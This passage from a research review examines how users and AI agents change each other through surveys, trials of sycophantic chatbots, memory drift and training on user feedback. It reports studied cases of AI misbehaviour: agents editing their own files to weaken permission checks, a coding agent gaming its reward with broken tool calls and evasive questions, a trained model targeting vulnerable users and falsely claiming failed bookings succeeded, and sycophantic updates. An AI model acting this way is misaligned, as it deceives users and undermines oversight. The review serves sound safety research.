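Usage logs also omit people once they lose faith in a product and stop using it. Researchers running a survey panel can keep surveying people after they stop using AI, and the one long panel on delegation shows the opposite trend from Claude Code's records.

The podcast network WRKdefined published an abstract describing six waves of surveys over ten months with more than 1,000 people in the United States. Respondents became less willing over time to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was largest for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI, thought of it as humanlike or had positive attitudes towards it were more willing to delegate and disclose.

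The design matches that of a panel run by IWM, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate and to disclose among its main subjects. According to IWM, the six waves took place between September 2024 and July 2025. The panel shrank from 1,007 people in the first wave to 434 in the last. If those who left were losing interest in AI, the real decline was steeper than the measured one. If they were enthusiasts with little patience for questionnaires, some of the measured decline may come from their leaving the panel rather than from people changing.

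The abstract gives no effect sizes and interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned what AI is good for and adjusted their reliance to match. This may be true, but willingness could also have fallen because the novelty wore off, privacy concerns grew, or people got a few bad answers. To show calibration, a study would have to find that people stopped delegating the tasks AI does badly and kept delegating those it does well. The stable result for professional writing is at most weak evidence of this.

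The two sets of results can both be right. Claude Code's users mostly do software work, where they can check the code by running it, and those with hundreds of sessions have chosen to keep using it. The panel survey covered a wider range of activities, including some where a mistake is personal and hard to detect. It also recorded what people said they were willing to do, and someone who reports being wary of delegating may still routinely approve an agent's actions.

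Neither source shows whether people's willingness depends on what the AI did. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about hypothetical situations involving AI agents, calls for long-term studies of whether users' boundaries change after an agent succeeds or fails. If willingness falls by about the same amount with any assistant, a scripted user is enough to reproduce the decline.

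### Attachment and expectations

Randomised trials can test whether an AI's behaviour changes the people who use it, because the researchers assign each person a kind of AI at random. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the AI's behaviour caused the difference.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, recruited 1,400 people in the United States and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever the user thought; a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing; a challenging one, which questioned the user's views; or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

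At the end, people in all groups still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic chatbot group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

Both differences are small. The effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups, was 0.19 for the preference and 0.20 for satisfaction. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 55 or 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

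The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on several other outcomes, including how well people felt others understood them (d = −0.08), intellectual humility (0.01), how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (0.06) and how much time they spent with others (−0.03). People felt increasingly understood by both chatbots over the weeks, and more so by the sycophantic one. Their mood after each conversation and their certainty about their views stayed flat or declined slightly.

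The change in where people would go for advice appeared early and then persisted, which suggests that short tests can detect it. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 592 people a single conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The three-week trial used different questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but its twelve conversations did not produce effects many times larger than the single conversation did.

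The trial's design could have made the effects larger or smaller than in ordinary use. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, and they removed leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies, so the two chatbots may have differed more than two commercial products would. But the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so only the user could adapt from one to the next, and any amplifying feedback between them couldn't build up.

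Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran an earlier four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the user's choice). Loneliness fell slightly on average, and so did socialising with other people, each with a regression coefficient of −0.02. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

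Time spent with the chatbot was more strongly associated with the outcomes. People who used it longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.10), lonelier (0.03) and less sociable (−0.05). But participants chose how long to talk, and a person who is becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. Daily use averaged 5.32 minutes and hardly varied over the four weeks, so the trial provides no evidence that people wanted more over time.

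The comparison between voice and text is closer to an experiment. After adjustment for time spent, people with the neutral and engaging voices ended up less dependent than people who typed, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 respectively. The adjustment weakens this evidence because the voices led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice against 4.35 with text. Adjusting for time that the chatbot's design affected can reintroduce differences between people that random assignment removed.

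Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. This starting score already included any attachment that formed in the first few days, and it strongly predicted the final score, with a coefficient of 0.76. As with the phrasing of requests, people differed more from one another than they changed over the following weeks.

### Learning, dropout and better models

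A comparison between beginners and experienced users adds together at least three things:

difference = learning + selection + product change

Experienced users can behave differently from new users because of learning, selection or product change. Learning means that experience changed the people who kept using the system. Selection means that those people already differed from everyone else at the start. The product may also have changed, through new models, features or default settings, because an experienced user's latest sessions usually took place later than her first ones.

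Following the same people over time removes selection effects. Hicke and Tomlinson did this by comparing each person's first and last quarters. Anthropic can link Claude Code sessions over time, so it could redraw its chart using only people who eventually reached 750 sessions. If these people auto-approved in 20 per cent of their first 50 sessions, most of the rise would come from individuals changing their behaviour, but if they already auto-approved in 40 per cent, almost none of it would.

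Product changes would still be a possible explanation. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole reason for longer turns, because turn length rose smoothly and did not jump when new models came out. This is reasonable evidence against an immediate effect, but users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth rise. Changes to default settings are a more obvious problem. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Beginners who join after that date will approve fewer actions by hand than earlier beginners did, even if they are no more trusting.

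This problem affects the Bing Copilot results less. Microsoft may well have changed its chatbot during those six months, but individuals' requests barely changed, so people could have learned a lot only if product changes happened to offset the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by using one version of one model and comparing groups over the same three weeks. About 16 per cent of people in the chatbot groups did not finish all 12 sessions, but the rate did not differ significantly between those groups.

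But the trials involved only twelve conversations or five minutes of use a day, far less than the average of 20 hours a week that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. Small effects might stay small with heavier use, since the changes in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial came early and then levelled off, but they might also grow. A trial of people discussing their friendships also cannot show what happens to a programmer's attention. Longer randomised experiments exist for search and social platforms (see "What long experiments on real platforms found").

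The strongest evidence is about how people make requests, which is also what changes least. Their way of asking settles within a few conversations and then changes by perhaps a tenth over six months, so a simulated user who never changes is a reasonable substitute for a real one in this respect. Attitudes towards the AI change with how it behaves, within weeks or even after one conversation, but the changes are small enough to be hard to see in any one person. Coding logs show people delegating more as they gain experience, but a general survey shows them delegating less, and neither can establish how much of the change is due to learning.

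Users' checking appears to change most. In one company's test, hired testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell by about 70 per cent within a session. The value of g for oversight, the strength of the user's reaction in the first section's model, is still unknown because none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would give similar programmers agents that ask different numbers of questions, then measure months later how many bad changes each group catches.

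## How changed users alter an agent's memory

An agent can't record how carefully its user is reading. If the programmer from the first section stops checking what she approves, her assistant can record only the effects, such as shorter messages, quicker approvals and fewer corrections. How much these change its later behaviour depends on how its memory works.

Most memory systems follow roughly the same steps. A language model picks out details from a conversation and writes them down as short notes. It may later merge or rewrite those notes. When a new request arrives, the system adds some or all of them to the model's input, and the model then replies or uses a tool. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, write the updating of memory as an equation:

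Sₜ₊₁ = Φ(Sₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here, Sₜ is the agent's memory at step t, oₜ is what it observes (including the user's message), aₜ is its action, and Φ is the rule for updating memory. A change in the user affects memory through oₜ. The equation doesn't specify where oₜ comes from, and most experiments on memory fix the observations in advance, so the agent's action at one step can't affect what the user writes at the next.

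### What gets stored

The best evidence about what ChatGPT remembers about real users comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Of the 2,050 memory entries in these histories, only 4 per cent followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96 per cent without being asked. Many users may not know what it has recorded about them.

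Most memory entries were accurate. A language model compared them with each user's history and rated 77 per cent as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and got an entry saying that the user likes Nirvana.

ChatGPT also stored lasting traits more often than passing moods. About half the entries contained psychological information. Of these, 73 per cent recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, and 14 per cent recorded emotions. A memory with this pattern probably wouldn't record that the programmer was annoyed on Tuesday, but it might record that she dislikes being asked questions, because a model could easily interpret her annoyance that way. That note would match her words but be wrong about how long they applied. *HabitusMem* (2026)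 identifies this as a general weakness of memories that record what a user said or did, because the agent can't tell an instruction for one situation from a standing preference.

Xu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations can loosen an agent's rules in this way. They had GPT-5.4 write 70 conversations about everyday tasks, each 24 turns long and free of malicious instructions, and ran them on OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory and operating instructions in text files. They scored any edits to these files that weakened permission requirements, expanded tool use or removed checks, giving more weight to edits to the core files.

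The average score ranged from 3.90 to 6.66 across four models. When the researchers planted one malicious instruction in each conversation, the average rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other two, so by this measure ordinary conversation changed the files about as much as an attack did. The score measures what the files contain but not what the agent does afterwards. The researchers also found the problem in conversations based on real users' interactions, but they did not test whether users change as an agent becomes more permissive.

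*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, gives an example of how an agent's memory of a user could cause harm. A user's preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to buy things without confirmation. According to the survey, agents use stored facts as evidence but apply stored preferences as instructions. A mistaken preference is therefore more likely than a mistaken fact to change what the agent does.

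### What repeated summarising does to a preference

Many systems consolidate their notes as they accumulate. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this ranges from merging similar notes to condensing groups of notes into general conclusions. The model often works from its own earlier summaries, so an error in one summary can carry over into the next.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how repeated summarizing could exaggerate a user's preference in an agent's memory. A user says they like mild spicy food. A summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually recommends ghost pepper wings. The example is invented, and the paper reports no experiment showing that this happens.

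It does propose a way to measure drift:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

E converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, M is the current memory, K is an accurate record of what happened, and sim measures how similar the two are. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites is at most T × ε. If the system checks its memory against the original conversations every N rewrites, the limit is about N × ε, plus any error that the check leaves behind. For 200 rewrites with a check every 20, the limit falls from 200ε to about 20ε. Real errors might be smaller than these limits because they could partly cancel out, and Lam and colleagues have not yet tested whether drift grows steadily. Their measure could also miss the problem in their own example, since it may rate "likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" as quite similar.

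In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had two models, Gemma and Qwen, repeatedly extract and consolidate notes from long test conversations. They then checked whether the notes still had the right timing and still showed whether an event was planned, uncertain or complete. At the first extraction, each kind of error appeared in 7 to 16 per cent of notes. By the fourth round, the two error rates were 70 and 78 per cent for Gemma and 91 and 93 per cent for Qwen. Other things also changed between rounds, including which notes the researchers tracked, so repeated rewriting may not have caused the whole increase.

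In one of the study's examples, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building one. This resembles a strengthened preference, although the study did not measure how strongly people held their preferences.

Other memory systems are more stable. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put one through 20 consecutive rounds of consolidation, about ten times more than in normal use. The rate of invented content in the new notes went from 26.6 to 24.7 per cent, so errors did not build up, although the rate stayed high. The system's retention of rare facts and the quality of its answers both fell by about 12 to 13 per cent. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), a system that aggressively merged conversations into summaries answered only 48.4 per cent of questions correctly. Systems with moderate settings did about as well as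 one that searched the original records, which scored somewhere between 75 and 82 per cent.

A preference can become stronger by losing detail, even if nothing is exaggerated. If "prefers fewer questions about small edits" loses its last three words, the programmer's assistant has a much broader rule. These experiments provide better evidence for lost detail than for exaggeration. The loss of rare facts could make this worse. If she approves hundreds of changes but says only once that shared settings are off limits, a summary could keep the pattern of approval and drop the exception.

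### From a stored trait to a tool setting

Some systems add every note to the model's input, while others search for notes that seem relevant to the request. A search can miss useful notes. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a simulated user's preferences were in memory but the agent did not retrieve them, so it did worse than an agent with a regularly updated summary. A search can also return irrelevant notes that share words with the request.

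Dabas and colleagues tested how irrelevant notes about a user affect an agent's actions. They studied five traits: impatience, cost-consciousness, a preference for simplicity, tolerance of risk and self-reliance. For each trait, they created three scenarios in each of seven professional fields, such as healthcare and finance, making 105 in total. In one scenario, the notes describe a user who skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The user's reading habits are no reason to choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

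Each agent did the task with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's personal life, and with memories that suggested the trait. The degradation rate was the share of important tool settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that suggested the trait. Most of the degradation therefore came from what the memories contained.

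Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios to produce this effect by having a model revise each one, over up to four attempts, to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. The rates therefore indicate how badly agents can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often they do. Some of the effect came from the wording of the memories. When they swapped in biased memories from other scenarios about the same trait, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its original drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41 per cent.

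The problem also affects real tools. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as having vulnerable settings. They caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 others. In one test, an agent made public a new software project that should have been private, exposing code covered by health privacy law. The researchers ran these tests on copies of the tools' specifications, so no real project was affected.

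Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its 0.07 with neutral memories. A second defence, a separate model that filtered memories by relevance, removed every biased one, but this was easy because the scenarios kept personal life and work apart. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

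The experimenters wrote the memories, so the main result shows how memory affects the agent's actions, not how users affect its memory. A further experiment partly covers how users affect memory. A language model playing the user mentioned the same details in conversation, and three widely used memory systems selected what to store. They often dropped the personal context and stored the trait as a general instruction, and the drift persisted. But the simulated user had the trait from the start, not because of the agent's behaviour.

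Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased memories and found that a small fraction could cause nearly as much drift as when all of them were biased. If that holds in ordinary use, a user's change of habit could affect an agent's actions even when it shows up in only a few memories. A few impatient remarks, for example, could change how the programmer's assistant acts.

### Whether memory makes agents more sycophantic

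Memory can also make an agent more sycophantic towards its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real people's conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for everyday questions, averaging 90 messages each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

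| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, a short user profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the effect of conversation history may have nothing to do with the user. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested,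 did not become significantly more sycophantic with either the profile or the user's conversations.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) examined which part of the memory process causes the problem. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality, they had language models write a short conversation in which a user expressed a related misconception. They then measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer that the misconception favoured. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it was given the full conversation, and between 18.1 and 41.2 per cent of the time when it was given notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On the science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent.

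The main cause seems to be that the systems leave information out of memory. Mem0, which had the highest rate on moral questions, mostly recorded what the user said and not how the assistant replied. Its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7 per cent) or challenged it (42.1 per cent), but fell to 6.9 per cent if the user accepted the correction after a challenge.

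A change in the user's habits could greatly affect what the assistant remembers. After two months, someone who used to reply "you're right, I hadn't thought of that" might just close the window. The assistant would have given the same correction, but its memory would keep only the user's mistake. A simulation would hide this problem if its users always conceded politely, and exaggerate it if they never conceded.

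The same process can also improve answers, so more agreement with the user is not always a sign of harmful drift. When the user was right and the model had initially been wrong, notes from memory led it to the correct answer in roughly 40 per cent of cases in science and medicine and more than 70 per cent of cases involving moral questions.

### What would weaken the effect

Recording both sides of a conversation is one of the more promising remedies. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that included the assistant's replies. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6 to 75.7 per cent. They don't recommend using the method as it is, because it had no way to update old summaries when new information contradicted them.

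Notes could also include when and why the user said something. *MemBubble* (2026), which tests how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, uses records that contain a time scope and a supporting quotation. Its procedure filters out passing emotions and requests tied to a particular piece of text before treating a record as a stable preference. A similar check might keep an agent from applying "just do it" beyond one afternoon's work. The check would be less useful if the programmer had become impatient in general, because the note would then be accurate, as it was in the original example.

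Another option is to let notes expire. Lam and colleagues describe a formula for how relevant a note remains:

w = exp(−(Δτ / η)^κ)

Here, Δτ is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the note, η sets how quickly notes fade, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an unused note has a weight of 0.37 after 30 days and 0.14 after 60. But each retrieval resets Δτ to zero, so if the assistant retrieves "prefers fewer questions" every morning, the note barely fades, even if the programmer has not said anything like it for months. Measuring Δτ from when the user last expressed the preference would avoid this.

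Users can correct the memory themselves, and the experiment in which users accepted corrections suggests that memory systems respond well to what users say. ChatGPT also lets people review and delete entries. This helps only if users notice a problem, and those who have stopped checking the agent's work seem unlikely to check its notes. Some safeguards could also block corrections. Lam and colleagues propose rejecting new notes that contradict protected facts in memory, but they acknowledge that this could stop an agent from learning about a real change, such as a new address.

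A second model can review changes to an agent's memory without relying on the user's attention. In Xu and colleagues' version, this model examines each change after an interaction and reverses those that look dangerous. This reduced their harm score to nearly zero for all four models, but it also reversed many harmless changes, so an agent with this safeguard would learn more slowly what its user wants.

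### How much of the loop studies have covered

No study described here has followed the whole loop with real people, in which an agent's behaviour changes the user, the changed user alters the agent's memory, and that memory changes the agent's behaviour. Jain and colleagues had some of the data needed to look for it. Their students' chatbot had the whole conversation so far as context, so its replies in the first week may have affected what the students wrote in the second. But the researchers compared replies with and without context and did not compare the two weeks. The models also gave their test advice after the two weeks were over, so that advice could not have affected what the students had written.

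*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) comes closer by having participants work with an agent over three sessions and rate how well it remembered and followed their preferences. The agent's notes became more detailed, and it improved compared with an agent without memory. However, the researchers assigned participants many of the preferences, which limited how far the agent could change them. Three sessions would also be too few to show habits that take weeks to form.

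The experiments on tool settings and sycophancy show that the contents of memory can change an agent's behaviour substantially. It is still unknown how much an agent's behaviour changes what users put in its memory, so the value of g for this route is also unknown. The early improvement participants reported doesn't resolve this, because the programmer's assistant would also have seemed to improve in its first few weeks, as it stopped asking the questions that annoyed her.

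## How changed users alter the training signal

An agent's notes about one programmer mostly affect only her. But if the agent's developer also trains the model on what users do, her approvals of work she hasn't read can change how the agent behaves for everybody.

### From a keypress to new weights

Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, is a simple example. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key and rejects it by carrying on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, show how these choices can teach a model to make a suggestion only when she has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

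0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, partly because it depends on the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

What the model learns depends on how carefully programmers read its suggestions. Suppose they accept 20 per cent of suggestions of a certain kind, and the average reward for these suggestions is −0.05. The model learns not to make them. If programmers become less careful and accept 30 per cent, the average reward rises to 0.05, and the model learns to make these suggestions even though they are no better than before.

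Other signals are rarer or vaguer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, which people attach to about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained a chatbot to write replies that scored well. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, with 8 per cent higher odds for each extra 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts. Whether people stayed was less suitable as a direct reward because it is hard to predict from a single reply.

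Meta also runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five user signals for training these characters and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes. They used these two signals to select example replies. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes how to train personal agents on what users type next, such as a correction or a second attempt at the same request.

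Products differ greatly in how often they update. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and collect data for the next step, and about five hours for Composer, its coding agent. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Over the eight weeks in which the invented programmer stopped checking, a model on Composer's schedule could change about 270 times and Meta's about twice. Frequently updated models would therefore closely follow a slow change in users' habits. "The mathematics of a model that changes its own data" covers whether repeated retraining eventually stabilizes.

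Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that live training has a safeguard simulations lack, because real people with work to do are less forgiving of a model that games its reward. In one example of such gaming, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which is a better safeguard than complaints if users have stopped paying attention.

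### Ratings, requests and departures

The average reward that a model θ earns from its users can be written as:

R(θ) = Σᵤ wᵤ Σₓ Pᵤ(x) rᵤ(x, θ)

Here, wᵤ is the share of feedback that comes from user u, Pᵤ(x) is how often u sends request x, and rᵤ(x, θ) is u's average rating of the model's replies to it. With static users, w, P and r are fixed, and only a change in the model can raise the reward. Real users can change how they rate the same reply, change what they request, or leave.

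Meta's experience suggests that records of people's preferences can go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons up to late September 2024. It picked the preferred reply 72.5 per cent of the time on September's comparisons but only 57.2 per cent on October's. When annotators had chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing. But the conversations and replies being judged changed too, so the annotators' tastes may have stayed the same.

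One way to deal with changing ratings is to compare each user's messages with her own earlier ones. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores a user's next message partly by its sentiment keywords, keeps a running average for each user, and learns from deviations from it. If the programmer becomes curt with everyone because of a deadline, her average falls and the agent soon stops treating her curtness as criticism. But the agent would also stop treating it as criticism if she had become curt because the agent had steadily got worse.

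Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, use per active user was 10.6 per cent higher with the first copy than with the second. This shows that the choice of conversations matters, but not that users had adapted. The older conversations included replies from earlier versions of the model, so they were out of date even if people were still asking for the same things.

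Some changes in requests would be hard to see in any log because they consist of what people no longer say. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, imagine an assistant that allocates work in a team and keeps ignoring the personal constraints people mention, until the team stops mentioning them. The assistant was trained on conversations between people, which contain little of this behaviour, so it doesn't ask about the constraints, and the team leader eventually abandons it.

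In Meta's data, a user who quits for good initially looks the same as one who takes a lunch break, because neither continues within 10 minutes. Once some users have quit, those who remain account for a larger share of the feedback.

A product can even look better when users leave. One of Meta's two main measures, engagement depth, is average use among people who used the product at all during the test. Suppose 50 people chat for 30 minutes a week and another 50 for 10 minutes, an average of 20. If an update drives away 30 of the lighter users, the average rises to about 24 minutes, although total use falls from 2,000 to 1,700. Meta's other measure, engagement breadth, counts everyone in the test and would reflect the loss, but only if people left during the seven-day test.

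### Harm learned from users who never change

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on the effects of such training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users' ratings. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated ones thumbs-up and the lowest-rated ones thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels.

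The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy setting and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the model often claimed that it had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error message and disliked hearing about errors.

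The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that they rated good advice highly. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background details and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Neither mitigation worked reliably. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the agent stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling instead.

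A fixed minority who rewarded bad behaviour was enough to cause this failure, so users did not have to adapt. The vulnerable 2 per cent were as vulnerable in the first round as in the last. In the advice setting, a user who took the risky action and enjoyed it might rate later messages more highly, but any such effect ended with that two-turn conversation. A developer can therefore test for this failure with static users, without knowing how people change over months.

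Simulations with static users could not show whether the 2 per cent would grow. A real user the agent keeps encouraging might come to depend on it and become easier to influence. Static users also could not learn to distrust the agent. A real traveller whose booking failed would find out at the airport and might never believe the agent again, but the simulated conversation ends long before that.

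The simulated users also couldn't leave. If the traveller deletes the app, she protects herself from further lies, but the developer still has the thumbs-up she gave when she thought she had a ticket. Her departure doesn't correct the model unless the developer counts it as feedback. Growing vulnerability would increase the harm and distrust would reduce it, so the experiment doesn't show whether using static users understates or overstates the long-term problem.

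*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the experiment to 11 models in three of the four settings, with half the users vulnerable. It measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to vulnerable users than to others. Larger models tended to show a smaller difference in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but a larger one in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for the much larger models in current products.

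Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would go wrong. The main exception was sycophancy scores in the advice setting, where models with safer scores tended to do less targeting.

The training method mattered too. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst 10 of 160 conversations in each round, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced fairly often, which they describe as a natural safety buffer. Safe replies could also earn high ratings in their settings, for example by being warmer or more personal.

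Fixed users remain common in newer training research. *PB-GRPO* (2026) trains agents in conversations of up to eight rounds with users whose personas and hidden preferences stay the same. *MIMESIS* freezes its simulated user while the agent learns. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen model plays friendly users who accept refusals, and the researchers continuously update the agent on these users' feedback.

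*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) is an exception because its simulated users' preferences shift partway through. Agents recovered from the shift if they learned both from asking questions before acting and from corrections afterward. But the shift is scripted and doesn't depend on what the agent does. The section "Experiments that can measure the effect of user adaptation" covers models of preference change that are learned from data.

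### Training on real people's reactions

Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on real users. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions. Users gave hearts 9.7 per cent more often with a moderate weight and 28 per cent more often with a high one, which raised the share of replies that received a heart from about 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent with the moderate weight and 16 per cent with the high one.

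The model with the high weight also included "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its replies, compared with 0.72 per cent originally, sometimes when the user had just said hello. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data, so the model learned to produce goodbyes. As in the simulated experiment, this required no change in users, because the reward wrongly counted an existing habit as approval of the reply.

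The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It included changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, brought users back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

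OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

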